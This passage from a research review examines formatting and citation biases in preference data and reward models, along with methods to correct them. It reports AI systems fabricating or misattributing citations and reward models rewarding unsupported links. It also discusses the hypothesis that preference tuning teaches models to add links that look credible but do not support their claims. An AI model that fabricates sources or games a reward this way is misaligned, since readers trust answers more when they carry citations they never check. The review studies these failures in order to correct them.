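If about one person in six prefers paragraphs, neither lists nor paragraphs can simply count as higher quality. Lists suit only some readers, whereas a correct date is better than a wrong one for everyone. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this difference between readers, and tuning can turn the majority's preference into lists for nearly everyone. Movva and colleagues instead learned each annotator's own weight on this one feature. Learning from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. They consider formatting safe to personalize,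 unlike political opinions, where giving people what they prefer could trap them in an echo chamber.

Whether an audit finds that people prefer lists therefore depends on which people it covers. Compar:IA's voters choose to take part, and Termignon and colleagues report wide use of the platform in schools and universities. The votes have no user identifiers, so nobody can repeat Movva and colleagues' analysis on them or check how many came from the same person.

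### What reading experiments can settle

Testing whether formatting helps readers, and not just whether they like it, requires giving people the same content in different formats and measuring how much they understand, how fast they find information, or how many mistakes they make.

Educational psychologists have studied a similar question in their research on *signaling*, the use of headings, emphasis, pointers and other cues to highlight the important parts of a lesson or show how it is organized. Zilinskas and colleagues summarize a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues that pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, signaling helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. It also reduced the mental effort they reported and drew their eyes to the relevant parts.

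This is good evidence against the strongest form of the bias reading, in which formatting never helps the reader. But participants in these studies learned from instructional media, where an author had decided which parts deserved emphasis. A tuned model that puts bold text in nearly every answer may do so regardless of which parts matter. If most of a page is bold, nothing stands out, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

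The meta-analysis also doesn't explain why bold text mattered less in longer conversations. Its closest test was whether signaling helps people less when they already know the subject, and it found no such difference. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore present their idea about cues as a hypothesis, which they propose to test by randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content fixed, then checking whether this changes votes more after one question than after several. In 2024, LMSYS had named randomized trials of length and Markdown as a next step.

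Votes alone still wouldn't show whether a format is useful or only attractive. In a fuller experiment, each participant would see one randomly chosen version of an answer and then respond to questions that the answer resolves. The formatting has improved the answer if people who see the formatted version respond faster or make fewer mistakes, but not if they only rate it higher. Some answers should contain planted errors, because a tidy layout could make readers less likely to notice a wrong step. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in mistakes from 20% to 15% requires about 900 participants per version. The experiment should also cover several kinds of request.

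## Whether links and citations go with better answers

Unlike bold text, a link can be checked. Anyone can see whether the page exists and whether it supports the sentence before it. The value of a list depends on the reader and the request, but a link to a nonexistent page is useless to everyone. Links could therefore be a better sign of quality than formatting, since finding a page that supports a claim takes work. But they are also easy to fake, because a model can write a plausible address for a page that doesn't exist.

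Preference models usually judge links without following them. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with a link in 87.25% of matched pairs, though it could read only the link's address and not the linked page.

### Three tests for a link

An auditor can test each link in an answer in three steps:

1. The address exists: a browser that requests it gets a page.
2. The page is relevant: it deals with the same subject as the sentence.
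3. The page supports the sentence: it contains the facts, dates and numbers that the sentence states.

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The town's library opened in 1932 and holds 400,000 books", followed by one link. The link could lead to any of these:

| Where the link leads | Exists | Relevant | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | No | – | – |
| The town's bus timetable | Yes | No | No |
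| A history of the library that gives 1932 but 250,000 books | Yes | Yes | Only the date |
| The library's annual report, with both facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The history of the library is the most misleading of the four, because a reader who skims it will find the right library and the right year. Splitting the sentence into two claims shows that the page supports one and contradicts the other.

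A link that passes all three tests shows that the answer is faithful to its source, but the source may be wrong. A real link can fail the first test if the page has disappeared or the site blocks automated visitors, so failure doesn't prove that the model invented the link.

### How often links lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, applied the first test to ten systems from 2024 and 2025. They requested every address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as stale. If it had none, they counted the link as fabricated. Five of the ten systems show the range:

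| System | Dead links | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Stale and fabricated links have different causes. A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index. GPT-4o's dead links had no archived copies, which suggests that the model wrote those addresses itself. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but they also count real pages that the archive never saved as fabricated, which raises the rates.

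Deep research agents search in many steps and write long reports. The two agents tested fabricated 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. This gap comes mainly from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than most of the simpler systems.

Link error rates look much worse when counted per answer than per link. If 5% of links are bad and each answer has ten links, about 40% of answers will contain at least one bad link. Search Engine Land reports that Gemini and Grok 3 gave invented or dead links in most of their answers in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review's 2025 test of eight AI search tools. An auditor comparing two studies should check which rate each one uses.

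Dead links are fairly easy to fix once an answer has been drafted. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The tool checks only whether a link works, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the sentence.

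### How often pages fail to support the sentence

Newer systems cite pages that don't support their claims much more often than they give dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on reports that 14 models wrote to answer 130 research questions. A program extracted each link and the sentences it was meant to support, and an LLM judge assessed relevance and support. The judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain.

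| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but about half the time the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Newer versions weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Later models may have improved.

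The method could have undercounted supported sentences. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own, which may have included sentences the link wasn't intended to cover. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, which the paper doesn't specify, it would have marked sentences as unsupported when their evidence came further down the page.

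Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links kept working and pages stayed relevant. The figures at 2 calls may be unreliable, because so little searching probably produced few citations. GPT-5.4's exact figure, 78.6%, could come from just 11 supported sentences out of 14. But its share also fell from 46% at 10 calls to 17% at 150. The team suggests that models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine.

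Short summaries may have a lower rate of unsupported claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. This fits the idea that combining fewer pages leads to fewer errors, although the two analyses used different questions and methods.

The number of links in an answer is a poor guide to their reliability. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, Rao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, with 9.4% dead, and GPT-5.1 gave 46, with 8.5% dead. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to trust an answer more because it has more links.

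### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how readers respond to citations. About 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others got citations to pages chosen at random from other people's questions.

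Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The search ran after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the citations couldn't have improved the text. But the search did delay the answer slightly, and the arena data in the previous section weakly suggest that people may rate slower answers higher.

Participants checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. This overstates how often they verified a claim, because checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. Participants who checked trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check.

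*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, increased trust in AI search results. If the people who label training data behave like these readers, a reward model will learn to score answers with links higher, whether or not the links are correct.

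### Public voters and researchers

The best evidence on how links affect votes comes from two arenas with very different voters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public arena for models with web search, which collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from people in 136 countries over seven weeks in spring 2025. The team extended the Bradley-Terry equation with features of the answers, as in style control. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its opponent had 23% higher odds of winning (a coefficient of 0.209).

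Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether voters cared if the citations were accurate. They had a language model break the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, or 33% and 31% higher odds of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

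That conclusion is plausible, given how seldom people check, but the two coefficients could be similar for another reason. An answer that makes twenty claims will tend to have more citations of both kinds than one that makes five, so both coefficients may partly measure how much an answer covers. Many of the "irrelevant" citations also came close to supporting their claims (a claim might go slightly beyond its source, for example), so a voter could have noticed the problem only by reading the page closely. 800 conversations are also too few to rule out a modest difference between the coefficients.

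With the number of citations held fixed, answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media won slightly more often, and answers that linked to Wikipedia won slightly less often. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that they cited Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about recent events. In those cases, voters may have been responding to how well the answer fitted the question.

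One comparison in the same work hid the citation links and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it in the ordinary chat arena. The version with search won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245, so searching made no clear difference overall. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the version with search. They couldn't see any links, so they must have been responding to the text, which is evidence that search can improve an answer's content.

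*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern among researchers. Its arena covers questions about scientific literature. The voters in the first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. A language model sorted the citations into those that supported the answer and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it.

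| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds, Search Arena | Change in odds, SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | +23% | +4% |
| Supporting citations | +33% | +17% |
| Irrelevant citations | +31% | −14% (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | +40% | +15% |

The obvious explanation for the difference is the voters' expertise. Researchers often know the papers in their field, and SciArena gives citations as author names and years, so a voter may spot a misused paper without opening it. The task matters too, because asking what has been published on a subject is asking for citations, while people looking for a restaurant or a news update may just want an answer.

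In SciArena, both models receive the same 30 passages from the literature, so a longer reference list doesn't mean that a model searched more thoroughly, though it may in Search Arena. SciArena also removes Markdown, which leaves fewer superficial differences for voters to notice. It groups irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so its negative coefficient may come partly from the contradictions. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them makes voters more careful.

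### More sources but fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and added 169 from ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions with expert judgments. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. An answer with ten citations, seven to one paper and one each to three others, scores only 1.36, although it also cites four papers.

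People preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. In SciArena, one standard deviation more diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and one standard deviation more citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the figures were +11.7 and −6.5 points. These preferences are compatible because, at the same level of diversity, extra citations will often repeat references to the same papers. The estimates are rough, and the intervals for diversity in SciArena and for the number of citations in ResearchQA only just exclude zero.

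Answers in ResearchQA end with a numbered reference list, but sometimes a citation in the text has no matching entry in the list, or an entry is never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. People can see these errors without opening a source, which may be why they penalized them.

Hou and colleagues' negative effect of citation count in SciArena seems to conflict with the small positive effect Zhao and colleagues found. Near even odds, Hou and colleagues' 3.5-point drop corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.14, compared with Zhao and colleagues' +0.039. The two teams used overlapping votes but different equations. Zhao and colleagues' coefficient includes any benefit of citing more sources, whereas Hou and colleagues assign that benefit to diversity and also adjust for length and for how much content is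 unique to each answer. A coefficient for "number of citations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the other features in the equation.

### How LLM judges treat citations

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs without access to the cited sources. For SciArena, the table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. An asterisk marks estimates that aren't clearly different from zero.

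| Judge | Diversity | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* |

All four judges in ResearchQA favored diverse citations more strongly than people did, and none penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list as people did. The judges differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically as a judge, penalized extra citations far more than people did. In the 2024 strip test, a judge from the same series favored the version with a link in 75% of pairs. A judge can favor a link over none and still penalize a long string of citations, so an audit should test both.

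The team then damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the text of the answers. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words of the titles lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to another paper's page, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop wasn't statistically significant for two of the four judges. The swapped addresses are the worst of these errors for a reader who clicks the links, but the judges couldn't open them, and a list with swapped addresses looks normal.

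### A reward model that penalized web addresses

Links can also lower an answer's score. In the HH-RLHF training data, the string `https://` appears only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. The answer with the link was chosen in 17% of these pairs, which corresponds to a weight of −1.55. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, links were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

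A reward model trained on HH-RLHF also learned to give links lower scores. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was probably built on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. In 2024, two researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of six of its layers, producing about 32,000 features per layer. They estimated how much each feature affected the score, then removed the 300 most influential ones one at a time and rescored the answers. Several features that lowered the score responded to parts of web addresses, such as the characters after `https` or the slash after `.com`. In one test, invented addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the five strongest address features didn't close the gap, so those five don't account for the whole penalty.

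The chatbots that wrote HH-RLHF's answers probably had no web search, in which case many of their links would have been invented. Penalizing links would then have been reasonable for those chatbots, but it would harm a model that retrieves real pages. Because links can be a sign of a bad answer from one system and a good answer from another, training a model with search on old preference data about links may make it worse.

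Results from this reward model are weak evidence about current ones. The model was small and separated chosen from rejected responses poorly. The researchers looked for features in only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 160,000, and their test prompts were short and artificial. They also didn't examine the 199 pairs in which people preferred the answer with the link. The model may have scored some of those correctly because other features outweighed the penalty. Movva and colleagues later applied sparse autoencoders to the preference pairs themselves (see the section on auditing preference data).

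### Whether preference tuning makes links less reliable

The measurements of fabricated and unsupported links compare finished products, which may differ in their preference tuning but also differ in their search tools, instructions and other training. None compares a model before and after preference tuning. Preference tuning may make links less reliable, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

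Preference tuning could plausibly teach a model to add links that don't support its answers. A reward model normally receives the answer but not the pages it cites, so it can score an answer the same whether or not its links support it. Even if raters check every link, the reward model can learn only from clues in the text, such as whether an address looks genuine. If raters don't check, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the labels may favor answers with links regardless of whether the linked pages support them. Tuning would then encourage the model to add links, and adding a link is easier than finding a page that supports the sentence. Whether links become more common would still depend on the data, and training on HH-RLHF would probably make them rarer.

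An auditor with access to the checkpoints could test this by giving each one the same questions and search results, then running the three tests on every link. The report should include the number of failed links per answer as well as the share that fail. If tuning raises the average from 4 links per answer to 12, and 25% fail the support test both before and after, the average answer goes from one unsupported link to three.

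## Correcting a formatting bias in training

Developers can correct a formatting bias by changing the preference pairs, the reward model, the tuning objective or the written instructions for raters and models. Most of these methods can't separate formatting that misled raters from formatting that helped readers, so developers have to decide how much formatting the tuned model should use, and for which requests, before choosing a method.

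### Deleting pairs

The simplest correction is to delete every pair in which either answer has the formatting feature. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, it removed 57% of their dataset. The resulting reward model had almost no preference left, choosing bold in 49.0% of matched pairs and lists in 52.5%. But its average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Deletion can also fail to remove the bias, since in an earlier experiment by the same team, DPO still increased the use of bold text and lists even though the reward model was trained without either.

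A developer who only balanced wins and losses could delete far fewer pairs. In the invented dataset from the section on auditing preference data, the answer with bold won 420 discordant pairs and lost 280, so deleting 140 of its wins, or 1.4% of the dataset, would make the counts equal. But if better answers do contain more bold text, the reward model will learn from the balanced data to penalize bold, for the reason given in the section on how habits form.

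Developers can also delete only the formatting and keep every preference pair. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. DPO on Dolci taught Llama-3.1-8B to use more formatting, including bold text, emojis, tables and horizontal rules. Their method, token filtering, drops the tokens that carry a feature and trains on the rest of the answer. It was one of the two most effective corrections they tried, and it generally preserved benchmark accuracy. It works less well for traits that run through a whole answer, such as a cheerful tone, because no small set of tokens carries them.

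Narrow corrections like this depend on knowing what to correct. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity on chosen and rejected responses, grouped the features that often occurred together, and predicted which groups would become more common after DPO. When they then ran DPO, their predictions for the dataset as a whole explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and their predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. One prompt-specific prediction was that links would become more common in answers about sensitive topics, and they did.

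### Adding counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual augmentation aims to correct a reward model's bias toward a feature by adding training pairs in which the answer with that feature is rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* starts from pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add it, for instance by turning prose into a list, and the chosen answer stays preferred. The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and continued training their reward models on them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar procedure but also automates the search for features. It generates explanations of what a reward model responds to, keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, and adds each of those features to rejected answers.

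Across the five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

These averages hide the result for formatting:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
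|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

For structure, which mainly means lists, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already preferred structure about as often as people did, and the new pairs pushed them below the human rate. With 100 queries per feature, a rise of this size could be chance. But a rise is expected from this method, because every added pair puts the list in the rejected response.

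The invented dataset shows how easily this can go too far. Adding 140 pairs with bold only in the rejected response would balance bold's 420 wins and 280 losses. Adding 1,000 would leave bold with 420 wins and 1,280 losses, and the one-feature reward model's weight would fall from +0.41 to −1.11. A real reward model would probably change less, since it can often fit the new labels using the better content of the chosen response. But the method doesn't stop the weight at zero, so the developer has to control the number of added pairs and test the reward model as it changes.

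### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the feature, with the winner picked by a coin toss. If a model scores the two answers $m$ points apart, its average loss over both possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Ties therefore pull a preference toward zero from either side, whereas counterfactual pairs keep pushing it down. Adding 700 ties to the 700 discordant pairs in the invented dataset would lower the win rate of bold from 60% to 55%, and adding 7,000 would lower it to 50.9%. No number of ties would make the weight negative.

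Thousands of extra pairs make training more expensive, and many of them teach the model nothing. Moya and colleagues show that the push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is zero if the model already scores both answers equally. Their Selective Tie Learning picks the ties that are likely to help most:

1. Train a model with DPO on the original pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the feature in each chosen response, for example by removing every emoji.
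3. Use the trained model to score both versions of each candidate, and keep the candidates with the largest gaps in either direction.
4. Add these ties to the original pairs and train again from the same starting point.

Under the team's simplified assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a gap of 2 points is expected to help about 300 times as much as one with a gap of 0.1. The team also tested a more elaborate rule that estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients. It did about as well as the simple rule at recommending hotels and slightly worse on the emoji dataset described in the section on how habits form.

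In the emoji test, accuracy was 68.4% with the 500 ties that had the largest gaps, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In the hotel test, seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, predicted the better hotel only during training. Accuracy in that test rose from 74.6% to 92.1%.

Selecting ties requires one additional training run and a scoring pass over the candidates. In the emoji test, the model still got almost a third of the pairs wrong. Both tests used a model with only 1 billion parameters and features that the researchers had planted, so they don't show how well the method works on ordinary preference data.

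The main difficulty with ordinary data is making pairs of answers that are equally good. An emoji copied into a safety answer adds nothing, so removing it doesn't change the answer's quality. Removing the numbers from a recipe may make it worse, and labeling the two versions as equal would teach the model that readers don't care about numbering. Developers can avoid this by asking people to judge the matched pairs and using their votes in place of the coin toss. If people prefer the numbered version of recipes 70% of the time, the model should learn a bonus of about 0.85 points for numbering in recipes.

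### Giving the reward model two heads

Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They gave it two outputs, or heads, that share the same underlying language model. One head, $r_A$, is meant to score the content, and the other, $r_D$, is meant to absorb the formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the label:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\ln\sigma\Big(\big[r_A(y_c) + r_D(y_c)\big] - \big[r_A(y_r) + r_D(y_r)\big]\Big).$$

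This loss doesn't determine how to divide the score, because moving points from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged. A second loss does:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \big|\rho(r_A, n)\big| - \rho(r_D, n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the content head's scores are uncorrelated with the count and the format head's scores correlate perfectly with it. The team calculated the loss separately for chosen and rejected responses, multiplied both results by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.2, and added them to the ranking loss.

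After training, the developer should keep $r_A$ and discard $r_D$. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated the model with $r_D$ alone, but this is almost certainly a slip. The method comes from *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which used the same two losses for length, kept the quality head and discarded the length head. The results also suggest a slip, since a head trained to follow the number of bold words would prefer the bold version in nearly every matched pair, and the published figures are close to 50%. Anyone who implements the method as Zhang and colleagues describe it could end up tuning a model to maximize bold text.

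Rare features caused another problem. If 3% of answers contain bold text, a batch of 16 answers has none about 61% of the time, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. When only a few answers have the feature, the estimate is very noisy. To fix this, the team used what they call reordering: they separated the pairs with the feature from those without it and skipped the correlation loss for batches with no examples of the feature.

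| Correction | Preference for bold | Preference for lists | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Two heads, bold only, without reordering | 56.0% | – | 76.1% |
| Two heads, bold only, with reordering | 54.5% | – | 85.6% |
| Two heads, bold and lists, with reordering | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

The right-hand column averages the four categories of RewardBench. With reordering, the two-head model lost almost all of its preference for bold text and lists without losing accuracy overall. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points on ordinary chat and rose by 4.6 on reasoning. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports that deletion hurt RewardBench scores and that both the two-head method and the paper's own new method brought the two preferences close to 50%. But its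 figures for the uncorrected model are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so this may not be an independent replication.

The RewardBench figures can't show whether the corrected model misjudges useful formatting, because Zhang and colleagues removed the test pairs that would reveal this mistake, those in which only one answer contained bold text or a list. They also didn't tune a language model on the corrected scores. *ODIN* tuned models on scores corrected for length, and found that they did better at any given length than models tuned with an ordinary reward model or a simple length penalty.

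The correlation loss can also overcorrect. Suppose the content head's score is $q + wf$, where $q$ measures content and $f$ is 1 if an answer has a list and 0 otherwise. The score is uncorrelated with lists only if

$$w = -\frac{\operatorname{cov}(q, f)}{\operatorname{var}(f)},$$

which is minus the average difference in content between answers with and without lists. If answers with lists have content that is 0.3 points better on average, the head has to subtract 0.3 points for the list itself. The 53.0% for lists shows no such penalty, but a dataset in which good answers use far more lists could produce one.

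Some methods correct a trained reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* compares the model's internal activity on formatted and plain versions of the same answers, using a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond strongly and consistently to the difference. It then suppresses those features whenever the model scores an answer. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects scores as the model produces them, adjusting for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. These methods take little effort to try on a public reward model whose training data is unavailable. A new bias against formatting would also raise the Hard score, so an auditor should check the Easy comparisons too.

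### Changing the tuning objective

A larger KL penalty limits every formatting habit at once, without new data or a list of features, but it also limits every improvement. In *ODIN*'s experiments, it kept answers from growing too long, but the tuned models won fewer comparisons.

Reward shaping is more selective. The developer subtracts a multiple of a feature's measured amount from each answer's score:

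$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

The measure $s$ can be a count of bold phrases or the activity of a sparse autoencoder feature. In Bhalla and colleagues' formatting tests, reward shaping and token filtering were the most effective corrections, though the results depended heavily on how they measured the feature. A single $\lambda$ penalizes a list in a recipe as much as one in a condolence letter. It can also be hard to set, because the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

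Bias-adjusted DPO learns the size of the correction from the labels. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number to the DPO loss for each annotator:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,(f_c - f_r)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the usual DPO difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias toward the feature. $f_c$ is 1 if the chosen response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $f_r$ is the same for the rejected response. Training fits the $\theta_k$ values along with the language model and then discards them. If a dataset doesn't record who judged each pair, a single shared value can replace them.

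The bias term changes how much each pair affects training. In MultiPref, a dataset with judgments by 227 identified annotators, Markdown won about 73% of the time when only one answer had it, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.98. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\theta = 0.98$, the weight is 0.27 for pairs the Markdown answer won and 0.73 for pairs the plain answer won. The total push toward Markdown is then $0.73 \times 0.27$ and the total push away from it is $0.27 \times 0.73$, so they cancel.

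This cancels any real benefit of Markdown along with the bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone are not enough to separate the two. Adding a constant $c$ to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias, leaves the predicted judgments unchanged. The labels therefore show how much more one annotator likes Markdown than another, but not how much all of them overvalue it. The choice of $c$ still has a large effect, because it multiplies the tuned model's odds of using the feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. By default, BA-DPO keeps the starting model's rate of using the feature. A developer can instead choose a target rate, or estimate the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased.

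Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on biases they had planted. They added signatures with gender-coded and race-coded names to UltraFeedback's answers and simulated 60 annotators who favored some of the names. Ordinary DPO raised a small Qwen model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. Across both attributes and two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift.

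The evidence on formatting is weaker. On MultiPref, ordinary DPO raised the small model's Markdown rate only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the variation between training runs, so the experiment couldn't show whether BA-DPO prevents a large increase in the Markdown a model writes. The team instead measured how much better each tuned model predicted annotators' choices when only one answer had Markdown than when both or neither did. A model that relies on Markdown should do better in the first case, because the annotators also favored Markdown. The difference was 6.6 percentage points with DPO and 0.4 with BA-DPO, so BA-DPO reduced the model's reliance on Markdown in judging answers.

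### Why correcting length can leave formatting behind

Developers most often correct for length, but this does not necessarily correct a formatting bias, even though formatted answers tend to be longer. A length penalty does not discourage bold text in short answers. If a developer instead prevents the reward model from using length, the reward model may rely more on lists, because longer answers tend to contain more of them. In LMSYS's arena data, the weight on lists was likewise larger when the equation left out length.

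Ferrara and colleagues tested this with R-DPO and SamPO, two versions of DPO that correct only for length. The table shows results for the small Qwen model. The gaps are in percentage points and measure reliance on each feature as before, so the target is zero.

| Training | Average tokens | Length gap | Answers with Markdown | Markdown gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 289 | – | 58.3% | – |
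| DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 61.8% | +6.6 |
| SamPO | 421 | +8.8 | 63.6% | +5.3 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 63.4% | −3.9 |
| BA-DPO for length | 341 | +1.9 | – | – |
| BA-DPO for Markdown | – | – | 59.2% | +0.4 |

SamPO left most of the Markdown gap in place and didn't shorten the answers. R-DPO shortened them but turned both gaps negative, which suggests that it replaced a preference for long, formatted answers with a preference against them. Even so, it didn't reduce the Markdown rate. When the team used R-DPO at its published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and the Markdown rate rose to 70%. This setting is extreme, but the result shows that a model can use more formatting while writing much less.

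Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this kind of shift from one bias to another *bias substitution*. They tuned a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without a length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Some of the accuracy loss may come directly from such a strong penalty rather than from greater confidence.

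Suppressing one formatting feature can also reduce others. When Bhalla and colleagues used token filtering or reward shaping to correct a single feature, such as bold text, the rest of the formatting generally moved back toward its pre-DPO level too. A developer who wants less bold text may therefore also lose useful tables.

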